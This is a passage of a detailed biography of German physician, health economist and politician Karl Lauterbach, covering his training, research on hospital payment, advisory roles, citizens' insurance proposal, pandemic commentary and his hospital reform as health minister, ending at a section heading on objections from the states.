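# Karl Lauterbach's professional career: physician, health economist, member of the Bundestag and federal health minister

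## Medical training, Harvard degrees and the Cologne institute

Karl Lauterbach (born 21 February 1963 in Düren, in the Rhineland) is a German physician, health economist and politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). He has sat since 2005 in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament, and he was federal minister of health from December 2021 to May 2025. Before that he ran a research institute at the University of Cologne and advised the federal government on health care. His main posts are:

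- from 1998: professor at Cologne and director of the Institute of Health Economics and Clinical Epidemiology (IGKE), on leave since 2005
- 1999 to 2005: member of the Council of Experts, the appointed panel of scholars that reports to the federal government on the health system
- since 2005: member of the Bundestag
- from 2008: adjunct professor at the Harvard School of Public Health
- 2009 to 2013: health spokesperson of the SPD parliamentary group, the organised body of the party's members in the Bundestag
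- 2013 to 2019: deputy chair of that group
- December 2021 to May 2025: federal minister of health
- since May 2025: chair of the Bundestag Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment (the research committee)

### Insurance, case fees and two disciplines

Nearly all of Lauterbach's work, as a scholar and as a politician, relates to how Germans pay for medical care. Most Germans have statutory health insurance, a public system that members pay for through income-related contributions. In July 2013, according to *Waiting times in the ambulatory sector*, about 134 non-profit sickness funds insured 89 per cent of the population and private companies the other 11 per cent. Members of a sickness fund can claim any necessary treatment if the doctor delivers it economically and to the current standard of medical knowledge.

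Private insurance is open mainly to civil servants, the self-employed and employees with high earnings, and it pays doctors more than the sickness funds do. *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status* (2008), which Lauterbach wrote with Lungen, Stollenwerk and two others, put the difference at 20 to 35 per cent for treating the same patient. It also noted the common complaint that members of the sickness funds therefore wait longer for an appointment.

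Hospitals are funded largely through case fees, which are flat payments for each patient set by diagnosis and treatment. This is called the DRG system, after the "diagnosis-related groups" into which hospitals sort patients. Each group has a cost weight, and the fee is that weight multiplied by a base rate in euros. At an illustrative base rate of 3,000 euros, a minor case with a weight of 0.5 brings in 1,500 euros and a major operation with a weight of 4 brings in 12,000. Within certain limits, the fee does not depend on how long the patient stays. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep stays short, but also to treat more patients, including some who would have done as well without an operation. As minister, Lauterbach aimed his hospital reform at the incentive to treat more patients.

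Epidemiology studies how often diseases occur in a population and what makes them more or less common. Clinical epidemiology applies the same statistical methods to medical care, for example to find out which patients get a given operation and how many of them benefit. Health economics studies what care costs, who pays for it and what the money achieves. Ulrich (2012), in *Entwicklung der Gesundheitsökonomie in Deutschland*, describes it as a branch of economics that became established in English-speaking countries from the 1960s and reached German-speaking ones about ten years later. The field was still fairly young in Germany when Lauterbach took it up, and he learned it in the United States.

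### Medicine in Aachen, Düsseldorf and San Antonio

Lauterbach first enrolled in mathematics and economics but switched to medicine at short notice because, he told the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), he wanted to do something of value to society. DAAD's profile, *Prof. Dr. Karl Lauterbach*, is a friendly portrait of a former scholarship holder, but it is the fullest account of why he moved from clinical medicine to health policy. He studied medicine from 1982 to 1989 at RWTH Aachen University, the University of Düsseldorf and the University of Texas at San Antonio, according to the official CV in the German Federal Government's *Karl Lauterbach is Federal Minister of Health*.

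By his own account, his time in Texas mattered most. He went there for the quality of American research, and in 1988 he saw that many poor patients did not benefit from the high scientific standard of American medicine because they could not afford the care. He recalled that he and his colleagues could often give seriously injured people only rough and ready treatment, since anything better would have cost the patients too much. He called 1988 perhaps the decisive year of his life and traced his interest in prevention to it. People often make turning points neater in hindsight, but the timing fits his account, because he enrolled at a school of public health a year later.

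Meanwhile he was working on his German medical doctorate (Dr. med.) at the nuclear medicine institute of the Jülich Nuclear Research Centre, not far from Düren. Nuclear medicine uses small amounts of radioactive material to make images of organs and to treat disease, so the thesis had little to do with his later subjects. The German Federal Government dates the doctorate from 1985 to 1990, which means that he began it as a student, as German medical students commonly do, and that it overlapped with his first year in Boston. The DAAD profile places the doctorate before Harvard. Both can be true if he finished the thesis before he left and the formalities lasted until 1990, but neither account confirms this.

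### The doctorate and the licence

In Germany, the medical doctorate (Dr. med.) is separate from the licence to practise medicine (*Approbation*), and a person can hold either without the other. According to *Informationsbroschüre Ärzte*, a brochure for foreign doctors from the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), the medical course normally takes six years and three months. Those who complete it can apply for the licence, but they must also write a thesis if they want the doctorate.

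Lauterbach belonged to the latter group for about twenty years. The Landesärztekammer Hessen (2022), the medical chamber of the state of Hesse, gave 2010 as the year of his German licence in an editorial on pandemic policy in the November issue of its journal. The evidence for this date is thin, since the year appears in brackets after his name with no supporting document, and the chamber is a professional body that does not issue licences. The official CV does not mention the licence. Still, the editorial appeared while he was minister, in a journal read by doctors, and no other date has turned up.

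If the 2010 licensing date is right, Lauterbach directed a medical faculty's institute, sat on the Council of Experts and spent his first years in the Bundestag without a German medical licence. None of those posts requires one, since none involves treating patients. But the date does affect how well the word "physician", which nearly every profile applies to him, fits. He has had the training since 1989 and the doctorate since about 1990, but the licence only since 2010. It is a weaker objection to the word that he works as a politician and runs no practice. Hahn (2024), a professor of health law, reads the legal concept of a physician as resting at least in part on the authority to practise, not solely on the work a person does.

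### Three degrees at Harvard

In 1989 Lauterbach moved to the Harvard School of Public Health in Boston, now the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A DAAD scholarship supported him until 1992, and he has said he could not have financed the studies without it. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats (CDU), funded a fellowship he held at Harvard Medical School in 1992 and 1993.

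Lauterbach earned three degrees at Harvard. The first was a Master of Public Health, a professional degree in protecting and improving the health of populations, in which he focused on epidemiology, health policy and management. He then earned a Master of Science in health policy and management, which covers how a country organises, finances and runs its medical care, and a Doctor of Science, a research doctorate, in the same subject. His supervisors were Marc Roberts and Amartya Sen, the economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on welfare and poverty.

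In September 2022, while Lauterbach was minister, the news agency AFP published a fact check on whether he had studied at Harvard, and the school's registrar confirmed all three degrees. The registrar's years differ in one place from those in the German Federal Government's CV of Lauterbach.

| Degree | Subject | Years in the government's CV | Year the registrar gave AFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master of Public Health | Public health, with epidemiology, health policy and management | 1989–1990 | 1990 |
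| Master of Science | Health policy and management | 1990–1992 | 1991 |
| Doctor of Science | Health policy and management | 1992–1995 | 1995 |

The registrar's dates and the CV's differ only for the Master of Science. The registrar is the better source for the year of an award because the school keeps the record of its own degrees. The CV lists consecutive periods of study, and the second may have been extended to meet the third. Any older profile that dates the doctorate to 1992 is three years too early. He started the doctorate that year, according to the government's CV.

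The public came to know Lauterbach during the pandemic as an epidemiologist, and Deutsche Welle's *Karl Lauterbach* describes him as a physician, epidemiologist, health economist and politician. He studied epidemiology at Harvard as part of a master's degree, and the institute he later directed has "clinical epidemiology" in its name. His doctorate, however, is in health policy and management. It trained him to analyse insurance systems, hospitals and incentives, and most of his later research was in the same area. "Health economist" describes him more accurately, though "epidemiologist" is fair if it isn't taken to mean that he spent his career tracking infections.

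Lauterbach was a visiting lecturer at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health from 1996. In 2008 he became an adjunct professor in its Department of Health Policy and Management, an outside teaching post he held while his main job was in the Bundestag. The school still lists him as an adjunct professor. As minister he returned once to give its Cutter Lecture, on epidemiology and turning research findings into policy, and once to speak at a seminar on a pandemic agreement among the G7 countries.

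### The institute in Cologne

In 1998, when Lauterbach was 35 and three years past his Harvard doctorate, the University of Cologne gave him a newly created chair. It was first called "health economics, medicine and society" and later renamed "health economics and clinical epidemiology". The chair came with the IGKE, an institute in the medical faculty. Rosenbrock (2021), in *Laudatio für Prof. Karl Lauterbach*, credits Lauterbach with founding the institute.

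Rolf Rosenbrock, a health scientist who sat with Lauterbach on the Council of Experts, described the institute's work in a speech when the German Society for Social Medicine and Prevention awarded Lauterbach a medal. A speech for such an occasion is not a neutral assessment, though Rosenbrock made clear that he did not agree with his colleague about everything. In the programme he described, medical care would follow scientific evidence rather than the standing of senior doctors, and governments would steer care by changing its structures and financial incentives. The money would come from the SPD's citizens' insurance, a single jointly financed system for everyone, including the privately insured. Citizens' insurance is a political demand as much as a research topic, which suggests that Lauterbach's work was already close to parliamentary politics.

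As a professor with his own institute, the IGKE, Lauterbach could choose which hospitals to study and which payment rules to criticise, but he had very little power outside the institute and could not change fees himself. Rosenbrock described this working life as largely self-determined, unlike that of a politician, whose agenda is mostly set by other people.

According to Rosenbrock, the institute published numerous books and articles on a wide range of subjects, mainly hospitals, payment and case fees, as well as several textbooks. One of these, *Gesundheitsökonomie* (Stock, Lauterbach and Sauerland, 2021), is an introduction to health economics for doctors and other health professionals. It reached its fourth edition a few months before Lauterbach became minister. Its first-listed editor, Stephanie Stock, works at the IGKE. Cologne described Lauterbach's own research fields as prevention,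 the quality of care and epigenetics, the study of changes in how genes work that don't alter the DNA sequence.

Lauterbach's page at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists a sample of ten papers, published between May 2003 and September 2005 in journals of health economics and medical decision-making, as well as kidney medicine, psychiatry and heart surgery. Afschin Gandjour, a researcher at the institute, is the first author of all ten, and Lauterbach is the last, a position customarily given to the head of the group in medical journals. This is normal for an institute director, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much he contributed to each paper.

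In a typical study, *Appropriateness of Invasive Cardiovascular Interventions in German Hospitals*, Gandjour, Neumann and Lauterbach (2004) examined whether German doctors were performing heart and artery procedures on people who did not need them. The study was first published in another journal in 2003. The question was prompted by Germany's high rates of these procedures. Per head, it had the highest rate in Europe of operations to widen the heart's arteries with a balloon, and the third highest rate of heart surgery with a heart-lung machine.

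To find out, the researchers used a definition of "need" from RAND, an American research organisation. A panel of experts reads the literature on a procedure and rates a long list of imaginary patients on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means the procedure is highly appropriate. A procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected risk by a wide enough margin. If the panel's median rating for a type of patient is 7 to 9 and the experts do not disagree, the procedure counts as appropriate for that patient. If the median is 1 to 3, again without disagreement, it counts as inappropriate. All other cases are classed as "uncertain", including any on which the experts disagreed.

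The team then collected data on 361 real patients from 121 randomly selected hospitals between December 2000 and August 2001. Of these patients, 128 had undergone the balloon procedure, 92 a coronary bypass (in which the surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery through a grafted vessel), and 141 an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck.

| Procedure | Patients | Inappropriate | 95% confidence interval |
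|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon widening of heart arteries | 128 | 2% | 0–5% |
| Coronary bypass | 92 | 4% | 1–9% |
| Clearing of the carotid artery | 141 | 3% | 1–7% |

That comes to roughly ten patients out of 361. Gandjour and colleagues concluded that there was little overt overuse, and that the share of inappropriate procedures was no larger in Germany than in other countries. They were more concerned about what doctors had left out. Only 38 per cent of the patients who had a heart procedure, about 84 of 220, had been given a stress test beforehand. This test records how the heart copes with exertion and helps to show whether a narrowed artery is doing harm.

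The result was awkward for anyone who took high numbers of operations as proof of waste, and the institute deserves credit for publishing it. But it is weaker evidence in German hospitals' favour than it seems. The 121 hospitals were only 52 per cent of those contacted, and hospitals with doubtful habits may have been slower to hand over their files. The confidence intervals do not account for that. The ratings for carotid surgery to which the paper refers date from 1992, so the standard for that operation was about eight years old. Most importantly, 42 per cent of the procedures were classed as uncertain. A country can have a very high rate of operations without many plainly wrong ones if its doctors operate freely in uncertain cases, and a study of this design cannot show whether German doctors did. Gandjour and Lauterbach continued to work on the topic. In 2005 they published a paper on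 when reducing overuse is worth the effort, using expensive blood pressure drugs as the example.

Lungen and colleagues examined the divide between statutory and private insurance more directly in their study of waiting times. They selected specialist practices in five fields of medicine around Cologne, Leverkusen and Bonn from the telephone directory, and called 189 of them to ask for an appointment. At that point, there was little hard evidence on the question in Germany, only complaints. The paper came out in January 2008, when Lauterbach had been in the Bundestag for more than two years, so his name continued to appear on the institute's research after he had stopped running it.

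He has been on leave from the IGKE since his election in 2005. Because he did not resign, sources differ slightly on the dates of his professorship. The DAAD lists it as 1998 to 2005, while the University of Cologne's catalogue of professors gives a start date of 1998 and no end date. The institute continued to publish without him. Its 2019 publications, listed in the University of Cologne's *Institut für Gesundheitsökonomie und Klinische Epidemiologie (IGKE)*, include studies of the costs of diabetes, the transfer of some diabetes care tasks from doctors to other staff, and whether clowns calm children before frightening medical procedures.

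## From government adviser to member of the Bundestag, 1999 to 2021

Lauterbach, then a 36-year-old professor, joined the Council of Experts in 1999, a year after he took over the IGKE in Cologne. The federal health ministry appointed the Council's seven members, who wrote reports for the ministry but had no power to make policy. The post gave Lauterbach regular access to the people who drafted health laws. Six years later he was a member of the Bundestag.

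### The Council of Experts and its report of 2001

A law that took effect in January 2000 gave the Council the new task of identifying, every two years, where patients in the statutory health insurance received too much care, too little or the wrong kind, and where the system could save money. The ministry had to respond to each report after presenting it to the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber through which the governments of Germany's 16 states take part in federal lawmaking. Its response to the first such report, *Stellungnahme des Bundesministeriums für Gesundheit zum Gutachten des Sachverständigenrates* (2002), describes how the Council did this work.

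The Council asked the main organisations in the health system and patients' organisations where they saw too much, too little or wrong care. It checked their answers against research and its own members' expertise. This was necessary because associations of doctors or hospitals have an interest in reporting shortages. The resulting report ran to about 1,800 pages and appeared in stages between March and December 2001.

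Before it could judge German medicine, the Council needed a standard. It treated care as meeting a need if the treatment was medically indicated and not merely wanted, if its expected benefit reliably exceeded its risks, if staff delivered it competently, and if the cost was acceptable for the benefit. Lauterbach's institute had applied a similar test to heart operations, though without the condition on cost. Three definitions followed:

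- **Underuse:** patients do not get a treatment although they have a recognised need for it, its net benefit is well enough established and it can be provided economically.
- **Overuse:** patients get treatment that they do not need, that has no reliable net benefit, that does too little good for its cost or that is provided wastefully.
- **Misuse:** care causes avoidable harm. This includes a necessary treatment that comes too late or not at all.

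The Council examined seven chronic illnesses and found all three problems. German medicine concentrated on acute illness and on repairing organs, even when chronically ill patients needed prevention, rehabilitation and years of coordinated care. Doctors departed from evidence-based guidelines, and patients learned too little about their condition to help manage it. The chronically ill were "bad risks" for sickness funds and doctors because the payment rules did not reward anyone for looking after them well. The Council did not regard spending caps as the main cause, since studies abroad had found the same faults in systems without caps.

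According to *Versorgungsbedarf im Gesundheitswesen* (2018), people in the field have accepted since the report, at the latest, that too much and too little care can exist side by side in the same area of medicine. The report had less effect on care itself. About ten years after it appeared, Knieps and Wolf wrote that the finding still largely held. Franz Knieps had headed the ministry's department for health care and health insurance from 2002 to 2009, so he knew the subject well and had no reason to be harsh.

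Outsiders cannot tell how much of the report is Lauterbach's work. The best account of his part in the Council comes from his fellow member Rosenbrock, in a speech for the 2020 Salomon Neumann Medal. Rosenbrock praised him as a precise and highly intelligent debater with a dry sense of humour, and said he kept the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews of medical studies, open on his computer during meetings.

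Rosenbrock also recalled arguments with Lauterbach that they never settled, about how far the findings of evidence-based medicine reach, the value of qualitative studies such as interviews, and the effects of economic incentives, above all competition, on health care. He thought Lauterbach's insistence on one kind of evidence sometimes became dogmatic, but acknowledged that Lauterbach would see it differently. Criticism in a speech of this kind probably deserves more weight than the compliments because it is unexpected.

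### A new party and a minister to advise

Lauterbach had belonged to the CDU for several years before he joined the SPD in 2001. Ulla Schmidt, an SPD politician, became health minister that year, and he became her adviser while also serving on the Council. The role carried no formal powers, but it put him in the unusual position of advising the minister who signed the ministry's response to the report he had helped write.

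Rosenbrock recalled that television crews set up outside the Council's meeting room more and more often to interview Lauterbach during breaks. He had the impression that his colleague was preparing for politics and learning how to turn research findings into political messages.

### The Rürup Commission: citizens' insurance or a flat premium

The government also appointed Lauterbach to the commission on the financing of pensions, health insurance and long-term care, known as the Rürup Commission after its chairman, the economist Bert Rürup. It reported in 2003. By then the government was negotiating savings in health care directly with the opposition, so in this field the commission had to decide how the sickness funds should raise money.

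The health insurance funds drew almost all their income from wages. Employees and employers each paid half of a contribution that averaged 14.4 per cent of gross pay, up to a ceiling of 3,450 euros a month. Labour therefore became more expensive when health care did, and when unemployment rose, the funds lost income and had to raise their rates. The Rürup-Kommission's *Nachhaltigkeit in der Finanzierung der Sozialen Sicherungssysteme* contains two rival plans for breaking the link between health insurance funding and wages.

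A group around Lauterbach proposed citizens' insurance. Civil servants, the self-employed and high earners would join the statutory system, but people who already had private insurance could keep it. Members would pay contributions on rent, interest and other income from capital as well as wages, and the ceiling would rise to 5,100 euros. In the long run, private insurers would sell only supplementary cover for treatment that is not medically necessary.

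A group around Rürup wanted a flat premium of about 210 euros a month for every adult, with children covered free. Employers would pay out their former share of contributions as taxable wages. People on low incomes would get a tax-funded subsidy, so redistribution from rich to poor would move from the sickness funds to the tax system.

The following example applies the commission's figures to two single employees who belong to an average sickness fund and whose only income is their wages. The amounts are in euros per month and combine the employee's and employer's shares.

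| System | Gross pay of 1,000 euros | Gross pay of 6,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of 2003: 14.4% of pay up to 3,450 euros | 144 | 497 |
| Citizens' insurance at first: 13.1% up to 5,100 euros | 131 | 668 |
| Citizens' insurance in the long run: 12.4% up to 5,100 euros | 124 | 632 |
| Flat premium of 210 euros, after any subsidy | 143 | 210 |

The low earner pays 143 euros under one of the subsidy rules that the commission tested, which limits what anyone pays to 13.3 per cent of gross pay. Gross pay here includes the employer's former share of 72 euros, so the limit is 13.3 per cent of 1,072 euros. Taxes cover the other 67 euros of the premium.

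The table overstates the flat premium's benefit to the high-earning employee, who would owe income tax on the 248 euros of former employer's contribution and would help to pay for other people's subsidies. In one of the commission's own calculations, which includes such taxes, households with a gross income of 70,000 euros a year gained the most from the premium, but only 1.3 per cent of disposable income. Households with between 10,000 and 40,000 euros lost 0.3 per cent on average. Under citizens' insurance, households below 40,000 euros gained about 0.2 per cent at first and 0.5 per cent later, while those above that level paid more.

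The main argument for citizens' insurance was fairness between people with the same means. Under the existing rules someone with a small wage and a large income from rent paid far less than someone who earned the same total in wages. High earners could also leave for private insurance, and those who left were mostly young, healthy and often single. Lauterbach's side said that privately insured people aged 30 to 40 could be expected to cost about a third less than sickness fund members of the same age. The figure came from his own institute's analysis of a survey of about 60,000 people, so the commission was relying on one member's research to assess his own plan.

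One objection was that citizens' insurance would still depend mostly on wages. Only 0.5 percentage points of the first 1.3-point cut in the contribution rate came from charging other kinds of income. The other 0.8 points came from the higher ceiling, and so from well-paid employees and their employers. Someone earning 5,100 euros a month would keep less than 25 cents of each additional euro after taxes and contributions.

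Supporters of the flat premium argued that it would separate the cost of health care from the cost of labour. To raise an average employee's take-home pay by 100 euros, an employer had to spend 265 euros under the 2003 rules and would have to spend 214 under the premium. Critics feared that a finance minister short of money could cut the subsidy, whereas sickness funds have to cover their members. The subsidy rule in the table would have left a gap of 10.2 billion euros a year in public budgets.

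The commission printed both plans without choosing between them, called the choice a question of social policy and asked politicians to settle it quickly. Two members, Claus-Michael Dill and Bernd Raffelhüschen, objected that neither plan would do much for future generations. They compared the benefits that the statutory health insurance had promised with the contributions it could expect, and put the shortfall at 215.4 per cent of a year's economic output. They estimated that citizens' insurance would reduce it to 213.2 per cent and the premium to 196.8 per cent. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about growth and medical costs over many decades, but they suggest that the dispute was mainly about who should pay.

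The parties soon took sides. The CDU's own panel, the Herzog Commission, rejected citizens' insurance and favoured a premium of 264 euros, as Opielka (2003) reported. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2003), a pro-market foundation, complained that Lauterbach and Rürup had given their models vague and misleading names that made a sensible comparison impossible. The complaint had merit because who belongs to the system and how members pay are separate questions, and the Rürup Commission itself noted that a flat premium could also cover the whole population.

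Lauterbach kept campaigning for his model in *Die Bürgerversicherung* (2004). He wrote that if every citizen were already in the statutory system and paid contributions on rent, interest and capital income, the rate would be only 12.4 per cent. This was the commission's figure for the final stage, which would have taken decades to reach because people with private policies could keep them. The rate for the early years was 13.1 per cent. Germany has adopted neither plan in full, and citizens' insurance has remained an SPD demand.

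### A direct mandate in Leverkusen

By 2005 Lauterbach was well known as an adviser but could still only make recommendations. He told DAAD that he ran for the Bundestag because parliament needed more specialists and would gradually lose power without expertise of its own. Rosenbrock suspected that Lauterbach also wanted to turn what he considered scientifically right into binding law.

Germans have two votes in a federal election, one for a constituency candidate and one for a party list. Lauterbach stood in Leverkusen – Cologne IV, which Rosenbrock described as a rather working-class constituency, and won the direct mandate, the seat that goes to the candidate with the most votes there. He left the Council of Experts that year. He won the constituency again in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021.

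His constituency victories mattered because the SPD did not always give him a safe place on its list. In 2021 the party placed him low on the list, but he won his constituency comfortably and did not need it. A politician who wins a constituency can risk annoying party leaders more than one who depends on them for a good list position.

### Offices in the parliamentary group

From 2005 to 2009, the SPD governed with the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and Schmidt still ran the health ministry. Lauterbach sat on the Bundestag's health committee, which examines and amends health bills, from 2005 to 2013. As one of many members, he had limited influence there.

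When the SPD went into opposition in 2009, Lauterbach became health spokesperson for its parliamentary group. He led the group's working party on health and argued for its positions in debates and in the media.

Lauterbach also sat on the supervisory board of Rhön-Klinikum, a private hospital company, from 2005 or earlier until 2013, which overlapped with his first eight years in parliament. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's managers but does not run the business. For four years, he spoke for the SPD on hospital payment while helping to oversee a company that lived largely on case fees. Members of the Bundestag may hold such posts if they declare them, but the conflict of interest is clear, whether or not it ever changed a position he took.

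Before the 2013 election, Peer Steinbrück, the SPD's candidate for chancellor, named Lauterbach as his choice for health minister. The SPD lost but then negotiated a coalition with the CDU and CSU. Lauterbach led the SPD's team in the working group on health, opposite Jens Spahn of the CDU. Such talks can matter more than years on a committee, because the coalition agreement largely determines which laws the partners will pass. Hermann Gröhe of the CDU became health minister.

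Lauterbach was a deputy chair of the SPD parliamentary group from October 2013 to September 2019. Deputy chairs coordinate the group's work across several policy fields and negotiate disputed bills with the coalition partner. The SPD was in government for most of those years, so he could help shape laws before they came to a vote. According to his instructor biography on the course platform edX, he was involved in more than 80 health laws. This count comes from his own side, and involvement can mean anything from drafting a bill to sitting on the committee that discussed it.

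He also continued to advise governments. From 2015 to 2017 he served on a commission on hospital reform that Gröhe had appointed, where he returned to the payment questions he had studied in Cologne. In 2018 and 2019 he chaired a panel that advised Berlin's mayor, Michael Müller, on the city's health sector.

In 2019 the SPD let its members choose new leaders, and Lauterbach ran for joint leadership with Nina Scheer, a fellow member of the Bundestag. Rosenbrock credited him with being the only candidate at the party's regional conferences to speak openly about the roughly ten-year gap in life expectancy between rich and poor. The pair lost, and Saskia Esken and Norbert Walter-Borjans became the party's leaders.

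Lauterbach was no longer a deputy chair by then. He moved to the committee on legal affairs and consumer protection and became the group's spokesperson on consumer protection, a lower-ranking post without formal responsibility for health. He returned to a medical subject in 2021, when he and members of other parties drafted a bill to liberalise the law on assisted suicide.

### A public voice in the pandemic

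When COVID-19 reached Germany in early 2020, Lauterbach held no government office and was not his party's spokesperson on health. He had trained in epidemiology, regularly read new studies and had long experience of television. Chancellor Angela Merkel took advice from him. By 17 December 2020 he had appeared on talk shows 30 times that year, more often than any other guest, and he commented constantly on Twitter.

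He favoured keeping new infections as low as possible. During the first lockdown in spring 2020, he warned that lifting restrictions too soon would do damage, and he was among those who predicted a second wave early. It came in the autumn, and the federal and state governments closed restaurants in November and most shops in December. In August 2021 he criticised the states for preparing schools badly for the new term. He also proposed admitting only people who were vaccinated, recovered or recently tested to long-distance trains. The federal government introduced such a rule that November.

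Rosenbrock said in his laudation that events had largely borne out Lauterbach's rather pessimistic forecasts, and he rejected the charge of alarmism. The second wave supports Rosenbrock's assessment, but many epidemiologists expected one, and he did not examine each forecast, so his verdict does not establish how often Lauterbach was wrong. He also said one could fault Lauterbach's remedies for concentrating too narrowly on state measures and leaving out modern ways of influencing how people behave.

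Lauterbach's prominence made him a target of hatred, and he received frequent death threats, many of them from opponents of vaccination. It also brought him support, and observers at the time thought it helped him hold his Leverkusen – Cologne IV seat in the September 2021 election. The SPD came first nationally, and he joined its team for the coalition talks on health. In December the new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, made him health minister.

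## Federal health minister, December 2021 to May 2025

President Frank-Walter Steinmeier appointed Lauterbach health minister on 8 December 2021, with the rest of Chancellor Scholz's cabinet. The SPD governed with the Greens and the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP). As minister, Lauterbach had to find majorities himself for the kind of measures he had urged on governments for most of the pandemic.

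### What the minister can decide

A German health minister's main power is to draft bills. Federal law sets most rules for statutory health insurance, so a minister who wins over the cabinet and the Bundestag can change what the sickness funds cover, how they pay hospitals and what members contribute. The minister can also issue regulations where a statute allows it, and supervises federal agencies such as the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), the national public health institute.

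Much else is outside the minister's control. The 16 states decide which hospitals their populations need and are supposed to pay for buildings and equipment, while the sickness funds cover running costs. Doctors, hospitals and sickness funds settle many questions among themselves. Their Federal Joint Committee decides which treatments statutory insurance covers, and regional doctors' associations distribute fees among practices. The minister can check whether such decisions are lawful but cannot normally replace them with his own.

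Lauterbach designed his hospital reform so that it would not need the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Some federal laws need that consent. On all others, the Bundesrat can call the mediation committee, where members of both chambers look for a compromise. The Bundesrat can then object, but the Bundestag can override the objection.

### COVID-19 and the two vaccination mandates

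Two days after his appointment, the Bundestag passed a law that required staff in hospitals, care homes and similar facilities to prove by 15 March 2022 that they had been vaccinated or had recovered from COVID-19. The coalition's parliamentary groups had introduced the bill before he took office, but he defended it in the chamber, calling it unacceptable that care home residents were still dying because people who worked there were unvaccinated. In May 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the requirement, which expired at the end of that year.

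Lauterbach and Scholz also wanted a vaccine mandate for the general population. The coalition could not agree on one, so the parties let their members vote freely. Supporters first proposed a mandate for all adults but lacked the votes, so they limited it to people aged 60 and over. On 7 April 2022 the Bundestag rejected this version by 378 votes to 296, with nine abstentions.

In November 2024 he said on a talk show that the Bundestag had been right to reject the mandate and that his tone in the debates had been excessive. The CDU/CSU parliamentary group, then in opposition, took this up in a list of a hundred questions about his record. In its January 2025 reply, *Einhundert Fragen zur Amtszeit des Bundesministers für Gesundheit*, the federal government declined to judge the mandate in hindsight because knowledge about the virus had kept changing. Both sides had an interest in the exchange,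 since an election was weeks away and Lauterbach's own ministry sent the answers.

The coalition let most nationwide restrictions lapse in March and April 2022, although infections were still very high. The mask rule on long-distance trains ended in February 2023, and the last rules for hospitals and care homes followed in April 2023. In April 2022 federal prosecutors announced that they had detained four people suspected of plotting to kidnap Lauterbach and cause a nationwide power cut.

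Three decisions from this period remained in dispute:

- **Vaccine purchases:** The CDU/CSU accused Lauterbach of ordering too much vaccine. According to the Bundesregierung, Germany bought 8.4 million doses outside the joint European contracts, and about 3.9 million of them expired and had to be destroyed.
- **The RKI's risk assessment:** The CDU/CSU asked whether Lauterbach had ordered the institute to keep its rating of the danger unchanged in early 2022. The government answered that he had discussed the matter with the RKI's president, Lothar Wieler, and that the ministry supervises the institute. It did not say whether he had given an order.
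- **A vaccination campaign:** The ministry had part of the work done by an agency that also ran SPD election campaigns, and commissioned it only orally. Federal auditors criticised this. The government insisted that it had kept to the procurement rules, but it now requires such contracts in writing and a second official to check them.

### The hospital reform

Lauterbach had studied case fees in Cologne and returned to them on the hospital commission of 2015 to 2017. As minister, he could try to replace them, at least in part. The bill he brought to parliament, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Versorgungsqualität im Krankenhaus* (2024), targeted the incentive these fees give hospitals to treat more patients. Even the opposition agreed that Germany needed a reform. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion complained of too many hospital sites and too many beds for too few patients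 in its motion of October 2024, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Versorgungsqualität im Krankenhaus* (2024).

A government commission delivered the basic plan at the end of 2022. After almost two years of argument with the states, the plan became the Hospital Care Improvement Act (KHVVG in German). *Bundesrat lässt KHVVG passieren* (2024), published in *das Krankenhaus*, summarises the law's three main parts. The journal is that of the German Hospital Federation (DKG), which opposed the law, but the summary is sober.

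Service groups divide hospital medicine into 65 fields. Each has minimum requirements for staff and equipment, and a state may assign a group to a hospital only if the hospital meets them. A small hospital that performs a few cancer operations a year without the right specialists would have to stop performing them. The aim is to move complex treatment to hospitals with experience of it.

Hospitals receive **holding payments** for keeping a service available, largely regardless of how many patients they treat. These payments replace a large part of the case fees.

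**The transformation fund** provides up to 50 billion euros over ten years for mergers, conversions and other changes to the hospital network.

The law also lets some small hospitals, mainly in rural areas, offer outpatient care where specialists or family doctors are scarce. It provides extra money for children's medicine, obstetrics, stroke units, intensive care and emergency care.

### How the holding payments work

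Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients a year at 5,000 euros each, earning 10 million euros. If 60 per cent of this becomes a fixed payment, it receives 6 million euros for keeping its departments open and another 2,000 euros per patient.

| Patients | Income from case fees alone | Income with 60% fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 (10% more) | 11.0 million euros | 10.4 million euros |
| 2,000 | 10.0 million euros | 10.0 million euros |
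| 1,800 (10% fewer) | 9.0 million euros | 9.6 million euros |
| 1,500 (25% fewer) | 7.5 million euros | 9.0 million euros |

With 10 per cent fewer patients, the hospital loses 400,000 euros instead of a million. If treating one more patient costs the hospital 3,000 euros, it makes 2,000 euros on that patient under pure case fees and loses 1,000 under the mixed system. A hospital therefore has less reason to operate in doubtful cases, but it may also become slower to admit people who need treatment.

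The statute is more complicated than this example. The institute that calculates Germany's case fees (InEK) works out the holding money for each service group in a state. It divides the money among the hospitals to which the state has assigned that group, mainly according to how many patients each has treated and how severe their cases were. This does not guarantee each hospital 60 per cent of its old income. InEK recalculates a share when the hospital's volume has changed by more than 20 per cent. The split also excludes nursing on the wards, which has had a separate budget since 2020.

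These rules matter most for a hospital that is losing patients. The hospital in the example would keep its full holding payment of 6 million euros if it lost 10 per cent of its patients, but a loss of 25 per cent would lead to a recalculation. If the payment then shrank in proportion, the hospital would receive 4.5 million euros plus 3 million for its 1,500 remaining patients. This total of 7.5 million is the same as it would have earned from case fees alone.

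### Objections from the states and hospitals

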